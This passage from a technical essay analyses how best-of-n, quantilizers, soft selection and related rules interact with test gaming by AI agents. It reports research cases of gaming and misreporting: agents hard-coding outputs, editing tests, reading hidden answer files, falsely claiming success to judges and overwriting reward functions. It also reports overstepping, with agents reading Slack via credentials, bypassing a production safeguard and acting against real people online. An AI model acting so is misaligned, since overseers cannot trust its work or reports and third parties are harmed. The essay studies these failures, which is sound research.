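| 12.6% (Sol, AISI cyber tasks) | 42% | 66% | 50% | 100% |
| 29.2% (Astra, AISI simulation) | 75% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 48% (Sol, hard or impossible tasks) | 93% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

A quantilizer's guarantee is worthless once p reaches q, because gamed runs could then fill the whole top fraction. When p is 12.6%, this is already the case for q = 1/8. The limit for best-of-n reaches 100% only if p does, but it stops being useful much earlier. It passes 50% at 77 candidates when p is 0.9%, at 11 when p is 6.3%, at 6 when p is 12.6% and at 3 when p is 29.2%.

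These limits assume that the selector prefers a gamed run whenever it finds one, so a high p doesn't prove that selection makes an agent worse. But when p is high, the designer has to rely on the quality of the selector, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

A designer who can accept gaming in 1% of tasks with best-of-8 needs a p of at most about 0.13%. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 2,400 independent runs without a single case of gaming. After only 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be 3%, and best-of-8 could raise that to 21%.

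### Frequency and severity

A gaming rate doesn't reflect how much harm each incident does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 9.9% of an agent's runs involve a trivial shortcut with a harm of 1, and 0.1% cause damage with a harm of 1,000. The average harm per run is about 1.1, and the rare damaging runs account for 91% of it. A test of 475 runs would have a 62% chance of including none of these damaging runs. If it did include none, the designer might accurately report a gaming rate of about 10% but would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of 11.

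Taylor's inequality accounts for severity if the designer knows the average harm of a proposal. Published tests mostly report the share of runs with an offence instead, and the offences differ widely. AISI counts as cheating both searching the internet for a solution and attacking a system that is not the target. Astra's serious flags on coding tasks included using a service credential to read Slack messages and changing a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard. According to Socket, Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, so a lower total doesn't rule out more of a particular kind of harm.

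Cheating can also become more harmful without becoming more frequent. AISI expects that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage when they succeed. A designer who measured p and the average harm on last year's model therefore couldn't rely on either figure for a newer one.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs, or 8%. It catalogued 19 such actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The 8% rate is within the range of AISI's ordinary cheating figures, but discarding these runs afterwards would not have undone what the agents did to their victims.

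## When each candidate is already optimized

A ratio cap limits only the optimization that the selector adds. By the time a selector receives its candidates, a coding agent has usually done most of the searching for a high score. Its developer rewarded it for passing tests during training, and while producing each candidate it reasons, tests its work and revises it. This second part of the search is called in-context optimization. The model's weights stay fixed during it, and whatever the agent learns is in its history.

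### Inside one candidate

Suppose a harness starts four runs on the date function and will keep the one that passes the most tests. In one run, the agent reads and runs the test file, and 10 of the 12 tests pass. It then changes the function to treat every fourth year as a leap year. Both failing tests now pass, but a test that spans February 1900 breaks because 1900 was not a leap year, so 11 tests pass. The agent reads the error message and excludes century years. This fixes the 1900 test but breaks one that spans February 2000, because 2000 was a leap year, so 11 tests still pass.

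The agent can now implement the remaining rule, that years divisible by 400 are leap years, or it can add a line that returns the expected number for the two dates in the failing test. Either change brings the score to 12. The selector receives only the finished patch, which is the agent's third version, and the agent has checked each version against the same score the selector uses.

Much of the selection happens during this search. If the agent kept rewriting the function until the tests passed, and every draft had the proposal probabilities given earlier, 80% of its finished runs would contain a correct repair and 20% would game the tests. This is the same split that the quantilizer with q = 0.5 produced, but without a selector. Adding a selector that only counts passing tests wouldn't help, since every finished run passes them all. In practice, the probabilities change after each failed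 attempt.

### What revision does to the gaming rate

An early experiment on this used essays instead of code. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 act as both a judge, which scored a college application essay and wrote feedback, and an author, which used the feedback to rewrite the essay. The process began with 23 essays by real applicants and ran for five rounds. Three human readers scored each version by the same rubric, without seeing the other versions. The model judge gave the revised essays much higher scores than the human readers did, and the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both sets of scores kept rising.

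A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay by itself, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the first judge's part in the revisions and not simply from using a model as a judge. The inflation was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues also describe concurrent work by another group, in which a model that revised tweets for engagement made them more toxic, so revision can also damage qualities the score doesn't measure.

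*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) compares single attempts with repeated ones. In one task, a user asks the model to confirm that everyone has completed a checklist for an expensive training run. Some of the model's own items are unfinished, and it earns a high reward only by recording the list as complete. In the repeated runs, after a low reward, the model received its score and a prompt to reflect on how to improve, then tried again with the earlier attempts in its context. GPT-4o-mini never gamed this task in 10,240 single attempts but did so in 2% of runs with reflection. Other models reached rates of up to 97%.

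Extra attempts alone can't explain GPT-4o-mini's result. With no cases in 10,240 attempts, its single-attempt rate is very likely below 0.03%, so even with ten fresh attempts it would have gamed the task at most 0.3% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can use reflection to find gaming that it almost never finds through ordinary sampling. Because the task offered no honest route to a high reward, we can't tell how often a model would choose gaming over an honest solution. Even with reflection, no model in the untrained runs rewrote its own reward function, which was the most serious kind of gaming in the study.

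*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on code. It took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that both were wrong. The model wrote a program, was shown one failing test and revised, for up to eight rounds. It couldn't change the tests, and its work was scored on a hidden set of correct tests. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse on the hidden tests after revising. Claude kept getting worse from round to round, although it improved steadily when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to follow whichever test it had seen last, so it often broke a program in one round and fixed it in the next.

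Most of these failures would not look like cheating to someone reading the code. In most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem to fit an incorrect test, then write a program for the reinterpreted problem. Hard-coding the wrong answer was less common. A model can therefore abandon a correct solution to raise its score while apparently treating the change as a correction.

An agent that remembers earlier tasks can repeat its gaming in later ones. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, let models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a file containing the answer hidden in the file system. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find and use the file, but after that they nearly always used it again. Two other models never opened it. Some of the repetition is unsurprising, since an agent that remembers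 where the answers are doesn't need to search, and some runs may have been more prone to gaming from the start. Even so, a designer who measured only first games would greatly underestimate the rate of gaming in a long session.

Revision doesn't always have a large effect. On tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average gaming rate from 33% to 38%. The 33% may already include some in-context search, because the agents had tools and could read the tests before submitting. Letting the agents flag a task for human attention and end the run made more difference. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

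### What training adds

Besides rewarding whatever passes the tests, reinforcement learning can teach a model to rely on feedback even when the feedback is wrong.

This effect appears in the results of Chen and colleagues, who also trained two small models to revise programs. The reward came from correct hidden tests, so training never rewarded a model for satisfying a wrong test. But the feedback during training was reliable, and following it generally earned reward. After training, gaming errors on the problems with swapped outputs rose from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 in R1-Distill 8B. Hard-coding accounted for about a third of Qwen's errors before training and about half afterwards.

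These error counts are not gaming rates, and part of the rise may come from the trained models having more correct programs to break. The behaviour was reversible, since adding examples with wrong tests to the training reduced the counts to 85 and 119, although the retrained Qwen model did slightly worse on a separate coding benchmark.

Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in their grid worlds and found that the observed reward rose while the hidden reward stayed flat or fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, because a model that can already find a rewarding route settles on it before discovering the safe one.

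Training a model on gaming it found through revision can also lead it to game on its first attempt. McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on its own successful attempts at a series of tasks that rewarded gaming. When the successes came from runs that allowed reflection, the trained model sometimes overwrote its reward function even without a chance to reflect, in two of three repetitions. Training on successes from single attempts never led to this. The overwriting was very rare, and the experiment was small.

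### Counting the bits

Training, in-context search and selection each change how likely a candidate is. Let T(a) be the probability of candidate a under the trusted distribution and M(a) its probability as a first draft from the trained model. P(a) is its probability as a finished proposal, after the model has tested and revised its work, and S(a) its probability after selection. Then

S(a)/T(a) = M(a)/T(a) × P(a)/M(a) × S(a)/P(a).

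The intermediate probabilities cancel, so the final ratio is the product of the factors from training, search and selection. The same holds for the total probability of any set of candidates, such as all those that involve gaming. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the product into a sum of bits, where each bit is a doubling of the probability.

Best-of-8 makes any candidate at most eight times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so it adds at most 3 bits of optimization. The table compares this limit with invented rates for the other two stages.

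| Stage | Gaming rate | Increase | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | 0.1% | | |
| First drafts of the trained model | 3% | 30 times | 4.9 |
| Finished candidates, after in-context search | 30% | 10 times | 3.3 |
| Best-of-8, at most | 94% | 3.1 times | 1.7 |

Before selection begins, gaming is already 300 times as common as in the trusted distribution, an increase of about 8 bits. Replacing best-of-8 with a single draw would remove the 1.7 bits added by selection but leave the earlier 8 bits. If the harness could apply best-of-8 directly to the trusted distribution, the gaming rate would be at most 0.8%.

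Real increases vary widely. *SpecBench* cites a benchmark by Thaman on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%, a factor of 23, or 4.5 bits. McKee-Reid and colleagues' results imply that repeated attempts with reflection raised GPT-4o-mini's rate on the checklist by a factor of nearly 70 or more, which is at least 6 bits. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, further submissions added only 0.2 bits. None of these increases was measured from a distribution that a designer would trust, and neither training nor in-context search has a built-in limit comparable to n.

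Counting bits also leads to an objection to quantilizers themselves. The claim is that a quantilizer with q = 1/2^k scores about as well as a perfect maximizer whose output can be only k bits long, give or take a constant number of bits. There is an argument in each direction:

- Suppose the trusted distribution produces plans by writing random bits. The best plan that fits into k bits then has a trusted probability of about 1/2^k. A quantilizer whose q is no larger than that probability draws only plans that score at least as well.
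- Take a fixed list of pseudorandom draws from the trusted distribution. About one in 2^k of them belongs to the top fraction 1/2^k, so one probably appears within a few times 2^k draws. Writing down its position takes slightly more than k bits, so a maximizer allowed that much output can name it.

On this view, quantilization merely restricts an AI's output, an approach that safety researchers had already considered and found insufficient.

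The first argument is weaker when the trusted distribution consists of human actions, because people are far less likely to type out a strange program than its length alone would suggest. Two systems that score equally well also aren't necessarily equally safe. But the comparison describes best-of-n accurately. With eight candidates, the selector's entire output is a number from 1 to 8, which is three bits. Those three bits can do little harm if the candidates are plans by careful programmers, but much more if each candidate is the result of a long search for a way past the tests. Selecting among four actions at each of 41 turns gives the selector 82 bits of output, which matches the cap of 4^41 calculated earlier, since 4^41 = 2^82.

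### Why milder selection can't go below the proposals' own rate

Suppose a share g of the proposals game the task and, for every threshold, a gaming candidate is at least as likely as an honest one to score above it. Suppose also that the selection rule favours higher scores, meaning its probability ratio never falls as the score rises. Best-of-n, soft best-of-n and quantilizers all satisfy this second condition.

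Let r_G be the average probability ratio of the gaming candidates and r_H that of the honest ones. The ratio never falls as the score rises, and gaming candidates tend to score higher, so r_G is at least as large as r_H. The probabilities after selection must add up to 1, which gives

g r_G + (1 − g) r_H = 1.

The weighted average of the two ratios is therefore 1, so the larger of them, r_G, can't be below 1. The gaming rate after selection is g r_G, and

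g r_G ≥ g.

With a single random draw, every candidate has a ratio of 1 and the gaming rate is exactly g. Milder selection can lower the rate to g but no further. In the date-function example, g is 10%, and a single draw also produces fewer correct repairs than best-of-2.

The condition on scores is easier to meet than it may seem. Gaming patches don't have to score higher than correct repairs. They only have to score higher than honest candidates taken together, and those include failures. Suppose that the score is simply pass or fail, every gaming candidate passes, and honest candidates pass with probability h. A random choice among the passing candidates then has a gaming rate of

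g / (g + (1 − g)h).

If 10% of proposals game the tests and always pass, they make up 11% of passing proposals when honest candidates pass 90% of the time, 53% when honest candidates pass 10% of the time, and 92% when they pass 1% of the time. Selecting by test results therefore does the most damage on hard tasks, where proposals may also game more often. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models gamed more often at each step.

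If gaming candidates tend to score lower than honest ones, the inequality reverses and selection reduces gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a result that may be related. Each new version of an agent came from rewriting its harness, and a numerical grade determined which versions survived. When tested on 38 combinations from a separate task, writing fast code for graphics processors, later versions gamed less often, even though this selection could have favoured tricks that inflate the grade.

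This doesn't contradict the proof, because the study used the grade to select among versions of an agent, not among candidates for the same task. It also couldn't identify which rewrites caused the improvement. One possible explanation is that a more competent agent has less need to game the grade. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results, which is consistent with this explanation.

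### How gaming is spread across tasks

Selection can change the gaming rate only on tasks where the agent games in some attempts but not others, so its effect depends on how gaming is distributed across tasks. The table shows the lowest and highest gaming rates that any selector could produce with best-of-4 when the average rate before selection is 30%.

| How the 30% is spread | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
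|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 0.8% | 76% |
| 60% on half the tasks, never on the rest | 6.5% | 49% |
| Always on 30% of tasks, never on the rest | 30% | 30% |

Concentration thus protects against a bad selector, but it also keeps a good selector from helping. If the agent always games the task, the only remedy is to change the model, the prompt or the task itself.

In Chen and colleagues' results, gaming errors were strongly concentrated in a minority of problems. They found these errors in 294 of GPT-5's runs and 297 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Assuming their usual 16 runs on each of the 184 problems, both models had an overall rate of about 10%. But GPT-5's errors came from only 30 problems, where about 61% of its runs contained them, while Claude's came from 57 problems, where about 33% did. If the rate were 10% on every problem, best-of-4 could raise it to at most 34%. If the errors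 were spread evenly over only the affected problems, the limit would be 25% for Claude and 16% for GPT-5.

How often a model cheats also varies with the kind of opportunity. In Roth and colleagues' games, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of its runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's leaked instructions in 60% of runs and edited them in about 6%. GPT-5 gamed 76% of Zhong and colleagues' altered software tasks but only 2.9% of their altered programming puzzles, although the harnesses also differed. To predict the effect of selection, a designer needs several runs on each task, because a single run per task gives the average rate but not how the rate varies between tasks.

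### What the selector knows

Selecting by the same score the agent was pursuing adds no information about what the designer wanted. In *SpecBench*, agents build large programs from a specification and a visible set of tests, and a hidden set checks whether the features also work together. In one experiment, Codex had to write a C compiler under AIDE, a search program that extends the highest-scoring version so far. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose a later version, a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

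Deliberate tricks like this were rare in the benchmark. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Further search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden results, and in the worst cases often widened it. Most agents also came close to a perfect visible score, so a selector that uses that score has little to choose between, however strongly it selects.

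Stronger selection helps when the selector has independent evidence of what the designer wanted and can use it to reliably rank honest candidates higher. AIDE had already found the real compiler, so a selector with access to the hidden tests could have kept it. A run in the experiment with swapped outputs may also contain a correct program that the model later spoiled, but the selector can choose that program only if the harness saves intermediate versions. If, on every task, each candidate independently has a 30% chance of gaming, a perfect selector lowers the gaming rate to 9% with two candidates and 0.8% with four. Milder selection would give up some of this benefit.

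The evidence remains independent only while the agent can't optimize against it. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful gaming fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored much of the honest performance but still allowed special-casing. *SpecBench* added more demanding tests to the visible set. The gap between visible and hidden results fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Tests the agent can see become part of the score it optimizes, so the selector needs others that the agent hasn't seen.

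A model that judges runs by reading them can also be misled by an agent's claims of success. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes an agent that failed several times to apply a filter on a website and then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) finds that misleading reasoning makes model judges pass more failed runs, and that warning the judges reduces the effect without eliminating it. Both papers study verdicts on single runs, so they don't measure how much misleading reasoning would distort a choice among several.

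An invented example shows why the number of candidates would matter. Suppose 30% of runs game the task and one in ten of those contains a false account that always convinces the judge. The judge ranks every other gaming run below the honest ones. With n independent runs, the judge picks a gaming run if at least one is persuasive or if all of them game, which happens with probability

1 − 0.97^n + 0.27^n.

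The gaming rate falls from 30% with one run to 11% with three, because the judge usually rejects unpersuasive gaming runs. It then rises as persuasive gaming runs become more likely to appear, and is back above 30% with twelve runs. Limiting n helps here, although the best limit depends on how often false accounts succeed.

A harness can also hide the agent's account of its work from the judge, as Kang and colleagues' harness does. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, the second judge's scores stayed close to the human readers' scores when it saw only the finished text. Hiding the account removes one way for the agent to persuade the judge, but the agent can still make false claims in code comments or in its program's output.

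## Milder selection rules and what they achieve

The persuadable judge in the last example did best with a few candidates and worse with many. Researchers first measured this pattern carefully in models that answer single questions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used best-of-n with a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then used these smaller models to select from the n candidates. As n grew, true quality rose, levelled off and then fell, while the selecting model's scores kept rising.

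### The curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues fitted the true quality R of best-of-n with a simple formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

R = d(α − βd).

Quality, R, is measured in standard deviations from the average quality of an unselected answer. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the score's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on a new experiment up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the results well.

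Here is the curve for invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Candidates | KL (nats) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at 147 candidates, but ten candidates achieve 83% of the maximum, so stopping too early loses little of the gain.

The peak depends on how good the reward model is, and therefore on its training data. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

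Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of selection grows with the data. They model true quality as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learned from M comparisons, and a share ρ of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, then no selector can gain more than

σ√(2 min{KL, ln(1 + 2ρM)}).

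Beyond a certain KL divergence, the data limit the gain, and further selection can only favor responses because of the reward model's mistakes. More data raises this limit slowly. If every comparison is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

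The theory doesn't determine which n a designer should use, because the upper limit and the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable depend differently on M. For 300,000 relevant comparisons, the turning point is about 1.6 million candidates based on the upper limit and about 2,100 based on the achievable gain.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Random errors in the score don't by themselves make quality fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are both normally distributed, expected true quality always rises with the score. If quality and noise have equal variance, expected quality rises half as much as the score. Since quality did fall in their experiments, the errors must have either had another distribution or depended on the answers' quality.

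The errors may have heavy tails, so that enormous errors are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that raises their share to 1% and leaves everything else in proportion has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but its average score rises by at least 10. Moving further into the tail can raise the score more with less divergence. Errors above a million have a probability of one in a trillion, and raising that to 0.1% adds at least 1,000 to the average score with a divergence of 0.02 nats. In both cases, at least 99% of the answers are no better than before. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the one-in-a-million error is about 4.75, and making it happen 1% of the time would add only 0.05 to the average score.

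A KL penalty therefore can't guarantee real improvement when errors are this extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argue this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* credits their paper with showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback can still lead to gaming under heavy-tailed errors.

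Best-of-n is less exposed because it uses only the ranking, so its ratio cap of n holds however large the errors are. But large errors can still remove its benefit. With the same error distribution and 10,000 candidates, the largest error is typically around 100 and the second largest around 70, so quality differences of a few units hardly affect which candidate wins, and the winner is little better than a random draw. Selection makes answers worse than average only if large errors occur more often on bad answers, as they do when agents game tests.

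### Following the score less closely

Most proposed remedies keep the score but weaken its influence on the choice. The simplest is to use a smaller n, which needs no new software, lowers the ratio cap, and, according to the fitted curve, avoids the decline.

Soft best-of-n keeps the number of candidates and randomizes the final choice. The algorithm in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* has three steps:

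1. Draw n candidates independently.
2. Give a candidate with score s the weight e^(s/τ), where τ is a temperature.
3. Pick one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights.

This temperature is separate from the one the language model uses to sample tokens. At a very low τ, the rule becomes best-of-n. At a very high τ, it becomes a single random draw. (Some of the papers use the inverse, 1/τ, so that a larger number means harder selection.)

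The rule approximates the optimal distribution under a KL penalty, which weights each output by e^(s/τ), where s is its score. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the optimal distribution and the rule's output is at most sinh²(1/(2τ))/n. With τ = 0.5 and n = 10 candidates, this bound is 0.14 nats. Matching it at τ = 0.1 would require about 40,000 candidates, so the guarantee is useful only for fairly soft selection. The guarantee also concerns only the score, so if the score is flawed, a close approximation to the optimal distribution will have the same flaw.

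Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a bound that is more useful for limiting rare harm. With scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the proposal distribution is at most the logarithm of

n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−1/τ)).

The same expression is a ratio cap. A candidate gains most when it scores 1 and all the others score 0. Its chance of selection from the pool is then e^(1/τ)/(e^(1/τ) + n − 1), and multiplying this by n gives the expression above. At τ = 0.5 and n = 10, the cap is 4.5, compared with 10 for best-of-10. The cap at that temperature stays below e², or about 7.4, however many candidates the harness draws.

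Aminian and colleagues also study regret, the shortfall in true quality compared with the best possible answer. Their upper bound for soft selection has one part that depends on the score's errors and another that accounts for the quality lost by randomizing. As selection hardens, the first part moves from the average squared error towards the largest squared error, while the second shrinks to zero. Hard selection therefore has the better bound when the score is perfect, but some intermediate temperature may have a better one when the score is mostly accurate and badly wrong in places.

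This comparison is between upper bounds, and the actual regret may be far below both. The bounds also grow as the best answers become rarer. If the top-scoring and the truly best answers each have a probability of one in 1,000, the bound rules out nothing unless the error is below about 1.6% of the score's range. Any particular long answer is usually much less likely than that.

In the experiment, a model with one billion parameters answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and a language-model judge supplied the ratings treated as true. With a strong reward model, hard selection among up to 256 answers worked well. With a weak one, quality fell at large n, and softening the selection reduced the fall. But the ratings under the weak reward model all stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so selection changed quality little there.

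### One gamed candidate among five

Suppose a harness has drawn five candidates for the date function and scored them between 0 and 1. One edits the tests, two repair the function correctly, and two are incomplete. The table shows each candidate's chance of selection under four rules. The top-40% draw picks one of the two highest-scoring candidates at random.

| Candidate | Score | Best-of-5 | Soft, τ = 0.1 | Soft, τ = 0.5 | Top-40% draw |
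|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the tests | 1.0 | 100% | 65.6% | 30.9% | 50% |
| Correct repair | 0.9 | 0 | 24.1% | 25.3% | 50% |
| Correct repair | 0.8 | 0 | 8.9% | 20.7% | 0 |
| Incomplete repair | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 0 |
| Incomplete repair | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2% | 9.3% | 0 |

For τ = 0.1, the candidates' weights relative to the highest are 1, e^(−1), e^(−2), e^(−4) and e^(−6). They add up to 1.524, so the gamed candidate's chance of being selected is 1/1.524, or 65.6%.

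The softer temperature produces the least gaming, but it returns an incomplete repair 23% of the time. The top-40% draw never returns an incomplete repair, and it has the highest chance of a correct one, at 50%. Its average score is almost the same as that of soft selection at τ = 0.1, and its chance of gaming is lower. All of these rules still select the gamed candidate at least as often as a random draw would (20%), for the reason given in the previous section.

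Now suppose the edited tests cause the scoring program to wrongly give that candidate a score of 2. Its chance of being picked under soft selection rises to 77% at τ = 0.5 and to nearly 100% at τ = 0.1. The top-40% draw still picks it half the time, because its rank is unchanged. Soft selection is therefore vulnerable to heavy-tailed scoring errors unless the designer first limits the scores or converts them to quantiles, as Aminian and colleagues did.

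### Tuning the strength of selection

Softening helps only if the designer picks a suitable strength. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* turns its condition for the best n into an algorithm called HedgeTune, which can also tune τ. HedgeTune estimates true quality at each score quantile from a calibration set and solves for the turning point. For soft selection, this is the point where a higher score no longer correlates with higher quality among the answers the rule returns.

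The same work introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as n in best-of-n. The designer tunes only μ, and the ratio cap is μ + 1, the average number of candidates. For evenly spread scores, best-of-Poisson stays within 0.007 nats of the ideal distribution that soft best-of-n approximates.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* first tested soft selection on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with the relationship between score and quality reversed at the top of the ranking. When the reversal affected the top 5% of answers, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n once there were around 50 or more candidates. A second test used small reward models trained on the choices of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning recovered the peak in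 true quality where there was one, and the best setting was no selection where the score was misleading throughout.

The method relies on a theorem that average true quality either moves in one direction as selection hardens or turns exactly once. The theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose the true quality of an answer at score quantile u is u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰. Quality then rises over most of the ranking, drops near the top and recovers at the very top, as it might if gamed answers outscored all but the best honest ones. The average for best-of-n is

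n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + 0.5n/(n + 100).

It rises to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 at n = 55 and climbs back to 0.46 at n = 1,000. The curve has only one peak when quality rises with the score and then falls without rising again. A designer with calibration data can check the whole curve instead of relying on the first turning point.

### Penalizing distance from the proposals

Another approach uses pessimism, the principle that a selector should assume the worst about options it has little evidence on. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to the distribution of selected answers. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), the resulting rule penalizes the chi-squared divergence between the selected answers and the proposals.

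Maximizing the average score minus b/2 times the chi-squared divergence gives a probability ratio of

r(a) = (s(a) − cut-off)/b

for scores above the cut-off and zero for the rest, with the cut-off set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio rises in a straight line with the score, whereas a KL penalty makes it rise exponentially. A harness can implement the rule by rejection sampling, accepting each candidate with a probability proportional to its ratio.

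If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b = 0.5 gives a ratio of 2s, the same as best-of-2. With b = 0.08, the rule discards the lowest 60% of answers, and the ratio rises from 0 at the cut-off to 5 at a score of 1. The average score is then 0.87, between 0.83 for best-of-5 and 0.90 for a quantilizer that caps the ratio at 5.

The rule's performance is guaranteed not to decline as the number of candidates grows, and it didn't decline in tests. But with most models and reward models, the rule struggled to beat best-of-n with the optimal n. Yu and colleagues, who include one of the rule's inventors, think it is too conservative because it penalizes every departure from the proposals equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there.

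### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues change the scores themselves. Their method, which they call caution, assumes that a reward model makes its worst mistakes on answers unlike those it usually receives. It works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary answers from the language model. They don't need labels.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer, taken from one of its layers.
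3. For each new candidate, measure the network's squared prediction error. The error tends to be large when the candidate is unlike the training answers.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and take the candidate with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B to answer questions from three benchmarks, but trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two benchmarks are MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

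| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination beat the reward model by 3.3 percentage points when each was at its peak and by 9.6 points at 512 candidates. The 15.5% improvement that Yu and colleagues highlight is relative and compares their method's peak with the reward model's result at 512. In their results, accuracy fell by 1.5 points from its peak, although they write that it rose steadily with more candidates.

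On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most ordinary answer using the penalty alone worked better than combining the penalty with the reward model. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that did not use the required answer format first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

The theoretical guarantee covers a simplified case in which true quality is a linear function of the answer's features. Under further assumptions about the networks, caution beats best-of-n by an amount that grows with the number of candidates.

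However, an answer can be unfamiliar without gaming the score. The small network learns from the model's own answers, so if an agent often special-cases tests, special-casing will be familiar and receive little penalty, while an unusual but correct repair could receive a large one. In the five-candidate example, a penalty of more than 0.1 on the edited tests alone would make the better repair win, but they would receive that penalty only if the agent rarely edited tests.

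### Voting among the winners

Best-of-n can also fail by being unreliable. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, found that with 64 candidates, about 175 of 500 mathematics questions had a success rate between 10% and 90%, so repeating the whole procedure could change the answer. On many such questions, the correct answer was still the most likely winner. Their method looks for that answer:

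1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Draw a random subset of m from this pool, with replacement, and record the final answer of its highest-scoring member.
3. Repeat this many times, typically 10,000, and return the answer that wins most often.

The repetitions reuse the existing scores, so they add almost no computation. The designer can set m to the square root of N or let the algorithm choose it by checking how stable the results are. But m can't equal N, because the highest-scoring candidate would then appear in 63% of the subsets and win every one.

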